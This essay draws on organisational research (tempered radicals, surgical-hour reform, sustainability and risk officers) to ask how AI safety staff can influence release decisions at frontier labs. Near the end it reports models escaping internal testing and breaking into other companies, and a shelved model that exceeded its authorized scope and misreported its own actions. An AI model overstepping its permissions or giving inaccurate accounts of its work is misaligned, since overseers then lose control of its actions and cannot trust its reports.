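*The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) gives an example of a merged goal from an oil platform. Rick Fox, an operations manager at Shell, met with 18 other leaders on the Ursa platform in the Gulf of Mexico in January 2000. They agreed on five goals, including "Respect and protect the environment" and "Every drop of oil as fast as possible". The following year, an onshore gas storage facility needed repairs. Ursa would have had to burn off its gas to keep producing, so the crew shut the platform down and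 did their own repairs at the same time. Because the shutdown was good for both the air and the company's profits, it doesn't show what the crew would have done if protecting the sea had meant leaving oil in the ground.

Arguing for a safety measure on business grounds is safest when the company and the public want the same measure for different reasons. Protecting a model's weights nearly fits this description, since the company wants to keep its property and the public wants to keep a dangerous system away from thieves. Even here, the company's business interest may justify less protection than the public needs, because keeping out a hostile government costs far more than keeping out a competitor.

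### Tempered radicals

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully coined the term "tempered radicals." Their 1995 paper, *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, defines them as people committed both to their organization and to a cause that is fundamentally different from, and possibly at odds with, its dominant culture. A safety researcher who likes the company but thinks nobody should be building superintelligence at this speed fits the definition well. Meyerson and Scully began with 30 interviews, and Meyerson later interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who called themselves change agents.

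Many of these employees relied on small wins. One activist persuaded her company to put recycling bins under the desks, then to set computers to switch themselves off, sell low-energy bulbs to staff and buy fair-trade coffee. Each step was minor, but together they got employees talking about conservation and suggesting more changes. Meyerson argues that small wins give people hope because they are achievable, and that they carry little personal risk. They are also usually too minor to provoke what she calls the organizational immune system, at least until they add up.

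Her most impressive case is Barbara Waugh, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research lab in the late 1990s. Waugh found that employees all over the company cared about environmental sustainability but didn't know about each other, so she planned a conference to bring them together. Eight months into the planning, the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Some of the speakers came from important customers, so Waugh renamed the event a customer visit, removed the posters that called it a conference, and quietly told staff that anyone could come. 150 people attended in September 1998. By 2004 the employees' sustainability network had about 500 members, and Hewlett-Packard gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices.

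Waugh gave the event a business label but kept most of its programme. Visitors heard about the profitability of green thinking, but also about how global corporations destroy indigenous cultures. The event's effect on the company is less clear, because sustainability was becoming fashionable in large corporations in those years and Hewlett-Packard might have adopted a supplier policy without Waugh. Meyerson studied people who identified with the role and had stories to tell, so her work provides little evidence of how often such efforts fail.

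Meyerson suggests that small wins may be the best antidote to co-optation, because they remind people of who they are and what they care about. Small wins may well protect a person's sense of having a cause, but a company that wants to avoid a large change has reason to allow small ones. An employee can collect them for years and feel uncorrupted while the company's main business stays the same. Some decisions also can't be split into small wins. A safety team can add tests one at a time, but a company either trains a model or doesn't. Meyerson accepts part of this, writing that collective action works better when the target is a significant shift in policy or resources.

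The role is also uncomfortable. *Tempered Radicalism*, a CGO Insights briefing from Simmons University on women in organizations, describes tempered radicals as ambivalent much of the time and says they can escape the feeling by leaving or assimilating. Assimilation can look like good strategy. One woman wanted on-site child care but feared that lobbying for it would cost her a promotion. She also feared that waiting until she was senior would delay it too long, which is the worry behind the effectiveness trap. Colleagues may test whether newcomers will make a fuss about small things, and each time newcomers pass by staying quiet, they strengthen the norms they hoped to change. As people learn to be insiders, according to the briefing, they may become less likely to use that position to help others.

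In an AI company the tests are probably just as small, such as whether a new researcher treats the launch date as fixed. No single concession amounts to selling out, so people find it hard to notice how far they have moved. Allies help them notice. The briefing describes Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive who thought her cosmetics company's advertisements stereotyped Caribbean women. She rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in another department before taking it to the advertising group, and the company quickly withdrew several campaigns. Withdrawing an advertisement costs little, though, and it's less clear what rehearsing achieves when the request is expensive and powerful people will fight it.

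### Two hospitals and the 80-hour week

Surgeons fought hard against a rule limiting the hours of surgical residents, the doctors who train in hospitals after medical school. Residents in the United States had worked 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003 the limit was 80, and a hospital that ignored it could lose accreditation for its training programme. Even so, first-year residents stayed within the limit at only a third of general surgery programmes in 2003–4.

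In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) compared two teaching hospitals in the same region, which she calls Advent and Bayshore. Both began preparing a year early, in July 2002, and she observed them for 15 months, starting three months before the change. They had 43 and 41 surgical residents, organized their work in the same way and introduced nearly identical plans. Each set up a night team so that interns could hand over unfinished routine work at about 6 p.m. and go home, instead of staying until 9 p.m. and returning at 4 a.m. But the night team's members were more senior than the interns, and in surgery juniors did not ask seniors to do such work for them.

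Staff surgeons and many senior residents resisted. They gossiped about interns who tried to hand over work, and they spent less time teaching those interns in the operating room, while interns who stayed late got the interesting cases. Interns at both hospitals soon gave up trying to hand over work. The hospitals also had about the same number of potential reformers. In private, 12 senior and chief residents at Advent and 11 at Bayshore told Kellogg that they supported the change, and 20 interns at Advent and 23 at Bayshore stood to gain from it.

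At both hospitals the reformers ate lunch together, complained about the old guard and worked up the courage to challenge it. About five months in, the reformers persuaded the directors of surgery to repeat that the night team had to accept the work, and the interns tried again to hand it over. Opponents on the night team "forgot" the tasks, and some operations had to be cancelled or rearranged. Surgeons and chief residents blamed the interns.

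The hospitals diverged from this point. Kellogg tracked 101 handovers between shifts, observing 56 herself and getting detailed reports of the rest. Before the programme, interns at neither hospital passed on routine work. Once practices had settled, interns passed it on in 91 percent of 35 handovers at Advent and in none of 30 at Bayshore.

Kellogg traces the difference between Advent and Bayshore to afternoon rounds, a daily team meeting. At Advent, each team met in a conference room or a quiet part of a ward. Everyone from the chief resident to the intern attended, and the night resident usually joined for part of it. Teams rotated, and in some months a team happened to include no opponents of reform, so its members could talk freely across ranks. Bayshore also had teams made up only of reformers, but they met in a lounge where other residents were using the computers. They kept to patient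 updates, and usually only the intern and one senior colleague attended.

Reformers could build resolve over lunch with friends, but the new system needed people of several ranks to change their work at the same time. Interns who no longer arrived at 4 a.m. had no time to write up their notes before surgery. In one Advent meeting, the night resident offered to write them, and the chief said that after a busy night the intern could do it later in the day. A night resident at Bayshore made an intern the same offer but didn't follow through one night. They had no meeting where they could sort this out, so the intern blamed himself, and the chief blamed him too. Reformers negotiated solutions together in 55 percent of the 31 private team meetings that Kellogg recorded at Advent, and in none of the lunch-table or call-room meetings at either hospital. Meeting across ranks also let an intern hear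 the night resident make a promise in front of the chief, which made the promise safer to rely on.

Advent's reformers trusted each other enough to keep handing over work even though opponents kept leaving it undone. The surgeons became angry, and the reforming chiefs could point to their own teams as evidence that handovers worked. After ten and a half months, the surgeons accepted a staffing change they had earlier refused. It gave an intern the night position that seniors had filled in rotation, which removed the most stubborn resisters from that role. Bayshore's surgeons also refused this change when reformers proposed it, but the reformers there had stopped pressing for reform, so the surgeons were under no pressure to reconsider.

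It seems that the surgeons gave in because the reformers kept a problem going until it became intolerable and had a tested solution ready, and that argument alone was not enough. But the tasks dropped to keep the problem going were lapses in patient care. Safety staff would find this hard to copy, because their job is to prevent lapses.

With only two hospitals, other explanations remain possible, such as the higher status of Advent's programme. Kellogg answers that Advent's reformers tried the change only in teams without opponents, which the hospital's status or general culture would not explain. But she accepts that the reformers there may have had more social skill, or connections she didn't see. Both hospitals also had committed reformers and supportive directors, so comparing them can't show how much these factors mattered.

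Advent's example is of limited use to AI companies because its junior doctors were carrying out a change that an outside body demanded and the directors wanted. A safety team that wants a slower release may have neither advantage. The point about meeting places probably applies better. Delaying a release requires cooperation from engineers, product managers and lawyers as well as the people who ran the tests, so a safety team that talks only to itself has the same problem as the groups at the lunch tables. Large company chat channels, like Bayshore's lounge, offer little privacy.

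### Ethics workers in technology companies

Technology workers who try to change their employers usually have no accreditation body to support them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues studied people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. They call these workers ethics entrepreneurs because they have to build support for every change through influence and personal charisma rather than formal authority. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to express as a metric. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on, which matters a lot if change requires the kind of trust Advent's teams built over months.

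The study documents decoupling from the inside. It also finds that individuals who pressed an issue took on high personal risk. That risk could be greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to protect.

Other studies of technology workers found similar barriers. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described employers that acted mainly after bad press or other outside pressure, and whose performance measures left out responsible AI work. If so, the best time to persuade managers to take up an issue is often just after a scandal, when some of the harm has already happened. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). The practitioners' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry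 should exist at all. Most could identify an ethical problem without help, but they often lacked the power to resolve it because they couldn't risk their jobs or because the company's incentives discouraged it.

The samples in these studies are small or self-selected, and people tend to remember their defeats. Safety staff at frontier AI companies also differ from the workers studied. Their skills are scarcer, and some of their executives say in public that they share their fears. That shared fear takes away the usual tool of employees without power, issue selling, which works on a manager who hasn't noticed a problem or doesn't think it matters. If Samuel Marks is right that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority, its leaders have noticed the problem and decided to continue anyway. Showing them one more alarming result may change little unless it also gives them more to lose by continuing.

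### Acting together

Employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to withhold their work or their approval. Google employees did this in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

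The protest clearly changed Google's conduct, which is hard to show for most individual efforts. But the contract was small by Google's standards, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, so the effect on drone warfare was probably slight. Google then dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. It had already become less tolerant of protest, firing dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The employees had no lasting say over the policy they had won, so management could reverse it once their leverage had weakened.

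OpenAI's staff showed much greater solidarity in November 2023, in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

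The board had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity and the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. The staff showed that this power meant little if nearly everyone was prepared to quit. Their motives were probably mixed. The board had explained itself badly, many employees admired Altman, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and most of their colleagues were signing too. A safety team that threatened to resign over a release would have none of this protection. It would be a small part of the workforce, and the other employees would lose money if it won. Selznick's point about leverage holds here, but the whole staff had the leverage, and they used it to remove a check on management.

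*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, appealed to a government instead of an employer. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. A limit on every company would avoid one weakness of the Maven protest, because the work couldn't simply move to a competitor. Supporting such a limit is also easier for employees, because they don't have to confront their own managers or refuse any work.

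The letter may have made it easier for the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to call for a slowdown at the UN Security Council, since chief executives don't want to lose their staff by calling for restraint. But the escaped models and Jacob Coxon's resignation came in the same year, so it is hard to credit the letter with much of the change. Calling for a slowdown is also much easier than slowing down alone, which the letter did not ask any company to do.

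## What sustainability, risk and diversity officers changed

The Google employees who won a pledge on weapons had no lasting say over it, and the company later dropped it. A company can make a concern last longer by creating an office for it, with a title, a budget and a person whose job is to keep raising it. Hundreds of companies have done this for pollution, financial risk and discrimination, so researchers can compare companies with and without such an office. They can't do the same for frontier AI companies, because there are only a few and all of them employ safety staff.

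Some of these offices were associated with better conduct, and others made no measurable difference. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the untested financial products that the officer might have been expected to limit.

### Sustainability officers

The chemical company DuPont appointed its first chief sustainability officer in 2004, and other large American companies followed. Weinreb Group, a search firm that recruits for the post, counted 29 people with exactly that title at publicly traded companies in the United States in 2011, 95 in 2021 and 183 in 2023 (Hatsios, 2023, *Chief Sustainability Officers*).

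The most favorable evidence on these officers comes from Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*. They studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2005 to 2014. They scored good and bad conduct separately, because a company can invest in cutting its carbon emissions and pollute a river in the same year. Across 442 companies, having a chief sustainability officer was associated with 1.342 more units of responsible activity and 3.338 fewer units of irresponsible activity, Chen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*. The scores covered community relations, diversity, treatment of employees, the environment and products.

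Fu and colleagues explain this result by arguing that a sustainability officer draws top managers' attention to social issues. Managers focus more on bad news than on good, because the public condemns a company for unsafe products more strongly than it praises one for generous sick leave. An officer therefore reduces bad conduct more than they increase good conduct. If this explanation is right, it is encouraging for AI safety staff, whose job is mostly to prevent harm.

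Companies that had both a board sustainability committee and an officer cut bad conduct by more, but the officer added less good conduct. Chen suggests that the officer and the committee may have disagreed about what counted as doing good, or competed for money and other executives' support.

The units come from a rating scale, so nobody can convert them into tonnes of pollution. Emissions data show the opposite pattern. Among S&P 500 companies that had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, those with a sustainability officer polluted more between 2006 and 2011. The researchers had expected them to pollute less, and the result held even after they tried to correct for differences between companies by matching similar ones. But among companies facing strict environmental regulation, those with an officer had lower emissions. The researchers attribute this to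 enforcement, which makes somebody monitor what a company emits and hold it to account.

These findings are hard to reconcile. Both samples come from the S&P 500 in overlapping years, and Fu and colleagues found the largest drop in bad conduct in industries with bad reputations, such as tobacco, which might be expected to include many heavy polluters. The findings probably conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Toxic emissions are a small part of the rating Fu and colleagues used, which also covers employees, products and local communities, so an officer could prevent several scandals while factories emitted as much as before. Emissions are the better measure for people who live next to a factory.

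The effect of appointing a sustainability officer also depends on the company's earlier record. Peters, Romi and Sanchez, in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*, found that companies that already performed poorly did not improve after creating the post. Those with a better record began to improve significantly, but only after three years. Hiring someone with sustainability experience helped the strong performers but not the weak ones, and weak performers that hired a non-expert got worse at first. The researchers concluded that the post may be more symbolic than substantive.

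### Why the companies that appoint officers are different

All of these comparisons share a weakness. Companies choose whether to appoint an officer, and those that do are different from the others even before the appointment.

In an invented example, an officer really does cut a company's pollution by 10 units. Companies that campaigners have attacked emit 120 units each, and they appoint officers to calm things down. Companies that nobody has noticed emit 80 and don't bother. After the appointments, the companies with officers emit 110 and the others still emit 80. A researcher who compares them will find:

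observed difference = effect of the officer + difference beforehand = −10 + 40 = +30

Companies with officers appear 30 units dirtier, although every officer did some good. The opposite error is also possible. If the cleanest companies appoint officers to publicize a record they already have, officers who do nothing will look effective.

Liu (2024), in *When Should Sustainability Have A C‐Suite Seat?*, argues that outside pressures and a company's own characteristics together lead it to appoint a sustainability officer. Some reasons for appointing these officers have little to do with the company's own conduct. *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad* (2023) reports that future-oriented chief executives are more likely to appoint a sustainability officer when rival companies behave worse, and less likely when rivals behave better. *Out of character* (2021) reports that Fortune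 500 companies were more likely to copy a new post in corporate responsibility if the chief executive who created it was a conservative. A company that follows a fashion need not be cleaner or dirtier than one that doesn't, which may make the officer's own effect easier to judge. But a future-oriented chief executive probably runs the company differently in other ways too, and the officer may get the credit for those differences.

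Researchers can partly correct for this in several ways. One is matching, which pairs each company that has an officer with one that doesn't but is similar in traits such as size and industry. *Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures* (Jasa, Le and Nie, 2025) used matching and still found higher ratings on all three measures at companies with an officer. But matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. The emissions study also used matching, and its result had the opposite sign.

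Another way is to compare each company with itself before and after the appointment. This controls for anything about the company that stays the same, such as its industry, but not for a change in its priorities. A board that has just decided to reduce pollution may appoint an officer and order new filters in the same month, and in the data the filters will look like the officer's work.

The best way to measure an officer's effect is to study a rule that forces companies to appoint one. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. A bank slightly over the threshold had to comply whether or not it cared about risk, so it can be fairly compared with a bank slightly under it. But this comparison measures the effect of officers whom the bank may not have wanted, and officers appointed willingly might achieve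 more. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, which uses the thresholds in this way, raises the possibility that banks treat the requirements as "nothing more than a nuisance".

The same problem is worse for safety staff at AI companies. If a company with a large safety team behaves more cautiously than its rivals, the team may have caused the caution, or worried founders may have both built the team and made the company cautious. There are too few companies to separate these explanations statistically.

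### What happens when support fades

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and began reversing federal climate policy. Weinreb Group (2025) still counted 215 sustainability officers that year, about 17 percent more than in 2023. Growth had slowed sharply, since the number had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, but companies had not abolished the post in large numbers.

This is weaker evidence of resilience than it appears. The count covers titles but not budgets or staff, and it may have been done too early to catch decisions that companies made later in the year. The firm that publishes it also makes its money by filling these posts. The officers themselves named growing regulatory requirements as one of the biggest changes in their role since 2023, along with the need to fit sustainability to corporate strategy. The 215 would still include an officer whose job had changed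 to mostly preparing disclosures for the legal department.

Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg saw such a change happen slowly at five large corporations operating in Australia, which they followed from 2005 to 2015. The companies, one each in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, had all publicly presented themselves as leaders on climate change. In *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (LSE Business Review, 2018), they report that all five went through the same three stages.

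In the framing stage, senior executives presented climate change as a business matter. They talked about innovation, opportunity and win-win outcomes, and avoided words like regulation and sacrifice. The global sustainability manager of a large industrial conglomerate spoke of "eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment".

Managers then had to make this concrete, which Wright and Nyberg call localizing. They saved energy, launched green products and campaigned for climate action, and for a while this served both the company's interests and the climate cause. They also built internal measures to show that this work benefited the company, such as money saved on electricity, sales of the new products and employee satisfaction.

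The last stage was normalizing. Shareholders, politicians, journalists and other managers kept criticizing the programmes, and eventually the companies scaled them back. They did so when profits fell, a new chief executive wanted to get back to basics, the government repealed climate legislation, or a new opportunity in fossil fuels came up. A senior manager at an insurer said the climate work "was all a nice thing to have in good times". Some companies merged their climate work into vaguer programmes on sustainability or resilience.

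The Australian managers justified climate work by its returns, so they had no argument for it when the returns fell. A safety researcher who argues for a fix by pointing to the company's losses has the same problem.

Five companies are a small sample, and Wright and Nyberg chose ones that had promised a lot, which left more room to retreat. The study also has no comparison group. Companies that never had a climate programme may have done worse than these five, even after the programmes shrank. Some of the gains probably lasted, since a company that has installed efficient lighting rarely removes it.

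### Risk officers

Banks are a closer parallel to AI companies than manufacturers are, because banks make money partly by taking risks. A bank's chief risk officer works for an employer that wants to take those risks without failing because of them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. The index covered whether there was a chief risk officer, whether that officer ranked among the top executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

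Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis came through it with fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that those with strong risk functions held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and traded less in derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

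Caution may explain both a bank's strong risk function and its low risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this in an appendix. Banks that had high tail risk in 1998, a year of turmoil in financial markets, scored 0.075 lower on the index than other banks, and they did not strengthen their risk functions any faster afterward. The 2010 version partly addresses the problem by comparing each bank with itself between 2000 and 2008, and Ellul and Yerramilli still found that a bank had lower risk when its index was higher. Permanent differences in caution can't explain that result, but a bank may have become more cautious and strengthened its risk function at the same time.

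*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied 157 large banks over the same years, 1995 to 2010. When regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. These banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared.

The risk officers need not have wanted a disaster. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose that they arrived with a professional goal of getting the highest return for a given amount of risk. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing 100, but its managers keep to about 60 because they don't trust their own estimates. An expert with better models can show them that 95 is still within the rules. The bank then takes much more risk, even though it understands its risks better. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell says the officers "rebranded themselves"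 and set out to reduce the margin of safety because it did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives helped them bring risk up to the limit the rules allowed.

The officers' presence may also have made everyone else less careful. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous. Pernell and her co-authors suggest that organizations do something similar, and that traders and their managers policed themselves less once their bank had an expert in charge of risk.

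Anette Mikes found in *Risk Management at Crunch Time* that chief risk officers had different ideas of what it meant to be a partner to the business. Some wanted an influential voice in major decisions, while others tried to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. She warned that people might expect things of a risk function that it was not set up to deliver. A regulator may assume that a bank's chief risk officer rejects risky proposals.

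The two bank studies can both be right, mainly because Ellul and Yerramilli studied what happens as a risk function gets stronger, while Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied what happens when a bank appoints an officer at all. In a hypothetical group of ten banks, five have no risk officer and a risk level of 100. Four have a weak officer, whose presence reassures the traders but who can't stop them, and a risk level of 115. One has a powerful officer and a risk level of 85. The five banks with officers average 109, so appointing an officer appears to raise risk, even though the bank with the powerful officer is the safest of the ten.

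The outcomes also differ. Tail risk is how badly a bank does on its worst days. Banks use some derivatives as insurance against such losses, so a bank could hold more derivatives and be safer. But the banks with strong risk functions traded less in derivatives, so the different outcomes can't be the whole explanation, and the difference in power probably matters more.

If this reading is correct, a weak safety office can be worse than none, because colleagues may become less careful when someone holds the safety job, even if that person has no power. The earlier calculation of a safety job's value omits this effect. It includes the trust that outsiders place in the company because of its safety staff, but not the trust that the company's own engineers place in those staff.

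### Diversity staff

Researchers can use diversity programmes to compare putting someone in charge of a problem with teaching everyone about it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined a survey of 708 private workplaces in the United States with the workforce figures these employers reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. This let them see who held management jobs before and after an employer adopted each programme.

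The programmes fell into three groups. The first tried to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback. The second tried to make women and minority employees less isolated through mentoring and networking. The third made somebody responsible for results, through a plan with targets, a committee or full-time diversity staff. Training and feedback did the least to raise the share of white women, black women and black men in management, and mentoring and networking had modest effects. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains. A diversity committee raised the odds that a manager was a white woman by 19 percent, a black woman by 27 percent and a black man by 12 percent. Full-time staff raised the odds by somewhat more than 10 percent for each of these groups of managers.

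A percentage rise in odds can make a small gain look large. If black women held 2 of every 100 management jobs at a company, a 27 percent rise in the odds would bring them to about 2.5, or roughly one more job in every 200.

Employers that had put someone in charge also got better results from training and mentoring. This is probably because a member of staff who has to report a number next year will check whether departments did what they had agreed to do after a course ended. Managers may also restrain their own biases if they expect someone to review their decisions.

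Later research has also found little benefit from diversity training. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a 2022 review that found small or no effects, and a large field experiment in which training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination. Psychologists carefully designed the courses in these studies, so ordinary corporate training probably does worse.

The selection problem also applies here, but less severely. Comparing each workplace with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but an employer that appoints diversity staff may have become more serious about diversity in the same year. That would not easily explain why training had so little effect, since employers who pay for courses presumably care somewhat too. It might explain part of the gap if a committee or a salaried post takes more commitment than a one-day course.

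Sending all of an AI company's engineers to a course on responsible development is the equivalent of diversity training. The evidence favours instead making a named person responsible for a specific result, such as the number of known vulnerabilities left unfixed when a model is released.

### Promises that regulators check

Efforts inside an organisation seem to work better when someone outside is checking. Employers under federal affirmative action rules got more out of some of their diversity programmes. Companies with sustainability officers tended to have lower toxic emissions where regulation was strict, and reformers at the two hospitals could point to a limit on working hours that the accreditation body enforced.

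*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses data on American industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Short and Toffel asked which of the facilities that made this commitment went on to comply better with the law.

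Facilities kept their promises to reform more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less often when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises reform to escape a penalty gets what it wants once the regulator accepts the promise, but steady inspection gives it a reason to keep the promise.

Facilities with a poor record were also much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. Their companion study, summarized in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, found that self-policing can help companies with a good record but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations. Peters and colleagues found much the same with sustainability officers.

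Facilities that choose to police themselves may differ from the rest, so this research also has a selection problem. But its outcome measure is good because government inspectors recorded compliance.

### What carries over to AI companies

A safety office probably affects everyone else's vigilance in AI companies much as it does elsewhere, because the effect depends on how people ordinarily divide work. An engineer who knows that a safety team will test the model next week has less reason to look for problems today. If the team has the staff and authority to catch what the engineer misses, the company loses little. If the team gets four days for testing and can only advise, the company may do less checking than it would without a safety team.

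The goals of safety staff in an AI company could change in the same way as the risk officers' did. Staff who measure capabilities precisely can help the company stop short of a threshold in its safety framework, or help it get as close to the threshold as possible. Managers who want to ship a model will value the second use more. A safety team might notice this change if its results were mostly being used to justify going ahead.

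Power matters too, though the studies differ on what kind. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives higher scores for rank, pay and an active committee. One person told Hatsios that it hardly matters whom a sustainability officer reports to so long as top executives support the work: "If they want to make it happen, it'll happen." Both may be true, because an officer can manage without formal authority while executives are supportive but has to rely on rank and decision rights when support fades, as it did at the five Australian companies. In an AI company, the most important decision right would be one over releases.

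Outside enforcement is the condition that recurs most often, but it is harder to apply to AI companies. Inspectors could check tonnes of toxic releases, hours on a hospital ward or the number of black women in management. There is no comparable measure of the chance that a model escapes human control. A regulator can verify that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that those tests detect the danger. Checking only that a safety office exists would be worse, and courts risk doing this when they treat a formal structure as proof of good conduct.

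Sustainability officers achieved more at companies with better earlier records. This suggests that a safety researcher choosing an employer will change more at a company whose leaders already care about safety than at a reckless one, where the need is greater. Even at the companies with better records, the officers took three years to show results. A frontier AI company can train and release several generations of models in that time, so a safety team that takes as long will influence only the later ones.

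Safety staff have another advantage over the officers in these studies, besides their scarce skills and sympathetic executives. Many alignment researchers do work that the product needs, while a sustainability officer seldom makes the product. This could make safety teams more influential than the average risk officer, but it could equally make them more useful to the company for reasons unrelated to safety.

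Nearly all the successes in this research are also improvements in an average over many small events. A diversity officer can lose most arguments over promotions and still raise the share of women in management over ten years. But the harms AI safety staff worry about most could come from a single release or a single stolen model, so a team that improves nine decisions out of ten may still fail to prevent them.

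## Who can stop a model, and when safety staff have prevailed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Safety staff do most of the testing, but none of the companies lets a safety team make the final decision.

### From test results to a decision

At OpenAI, safety staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and write one report on the results and another on the safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges how much risk is left and recommends whether to deploy the model, as OpenAI explained when it revised the procedure in April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that a board committee oversees these decisions and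 can delay a launch.

Company leaders brief that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the executives who want to launch a model also tell the board how dangerous it is. The committee can ask for more information, but its members must first suspect that something is missing.

Anthropic comes closer to giving someone the right to make decisions on safety grounds. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together approved training and deployment decisions. But the officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so the right belonged to top management rather than to the safety staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in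 July, describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose members may not directly hold company stock. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since April 2026 the trust can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

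Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who can stop a model. In the 2025 versions, staff test models against "critical capability levels", and internal councils of senior people review the response when a model gets close to one. The framework doesn't give any safety team a veto or state a role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety finding has ever delayed one of Google's models.

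| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Safety staff, plus some outside testers | Safety staff, plus some outside reviewers | Safety staff, plus some outside testers |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff, through written reports | Safety staff, through written reports |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
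| Who can overrule | Board committee | Board; the trust must also approve in special cases | Not stated |
| What the board sees | Leadership's briefings | Risk reports and decisions | Not stated |
| Safety team's decision right | None | None, unless the officer counts as safety staff | None |

Safety staff have more power than the table suggests when a framework requires a specific action in response to a test result. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for the most dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The staff who run the test can't order anyone to stop, but executives who want to continue without those safeguards must either dispute the result or break a published rule.

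A veto over releases would also leave much of the danger in place, because models can cause harm before they are released. The models that broke into Hugging Face and other companies in 2026 were still in internal testing and nobody had decided to release them, so a safety team with full control over launches would not have prevented the breaches.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new version was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On September 28, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had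 raised the concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relays the Journal's report.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in public. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), she said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The model would go beyond its assignment without checking back, and it failed to tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken.

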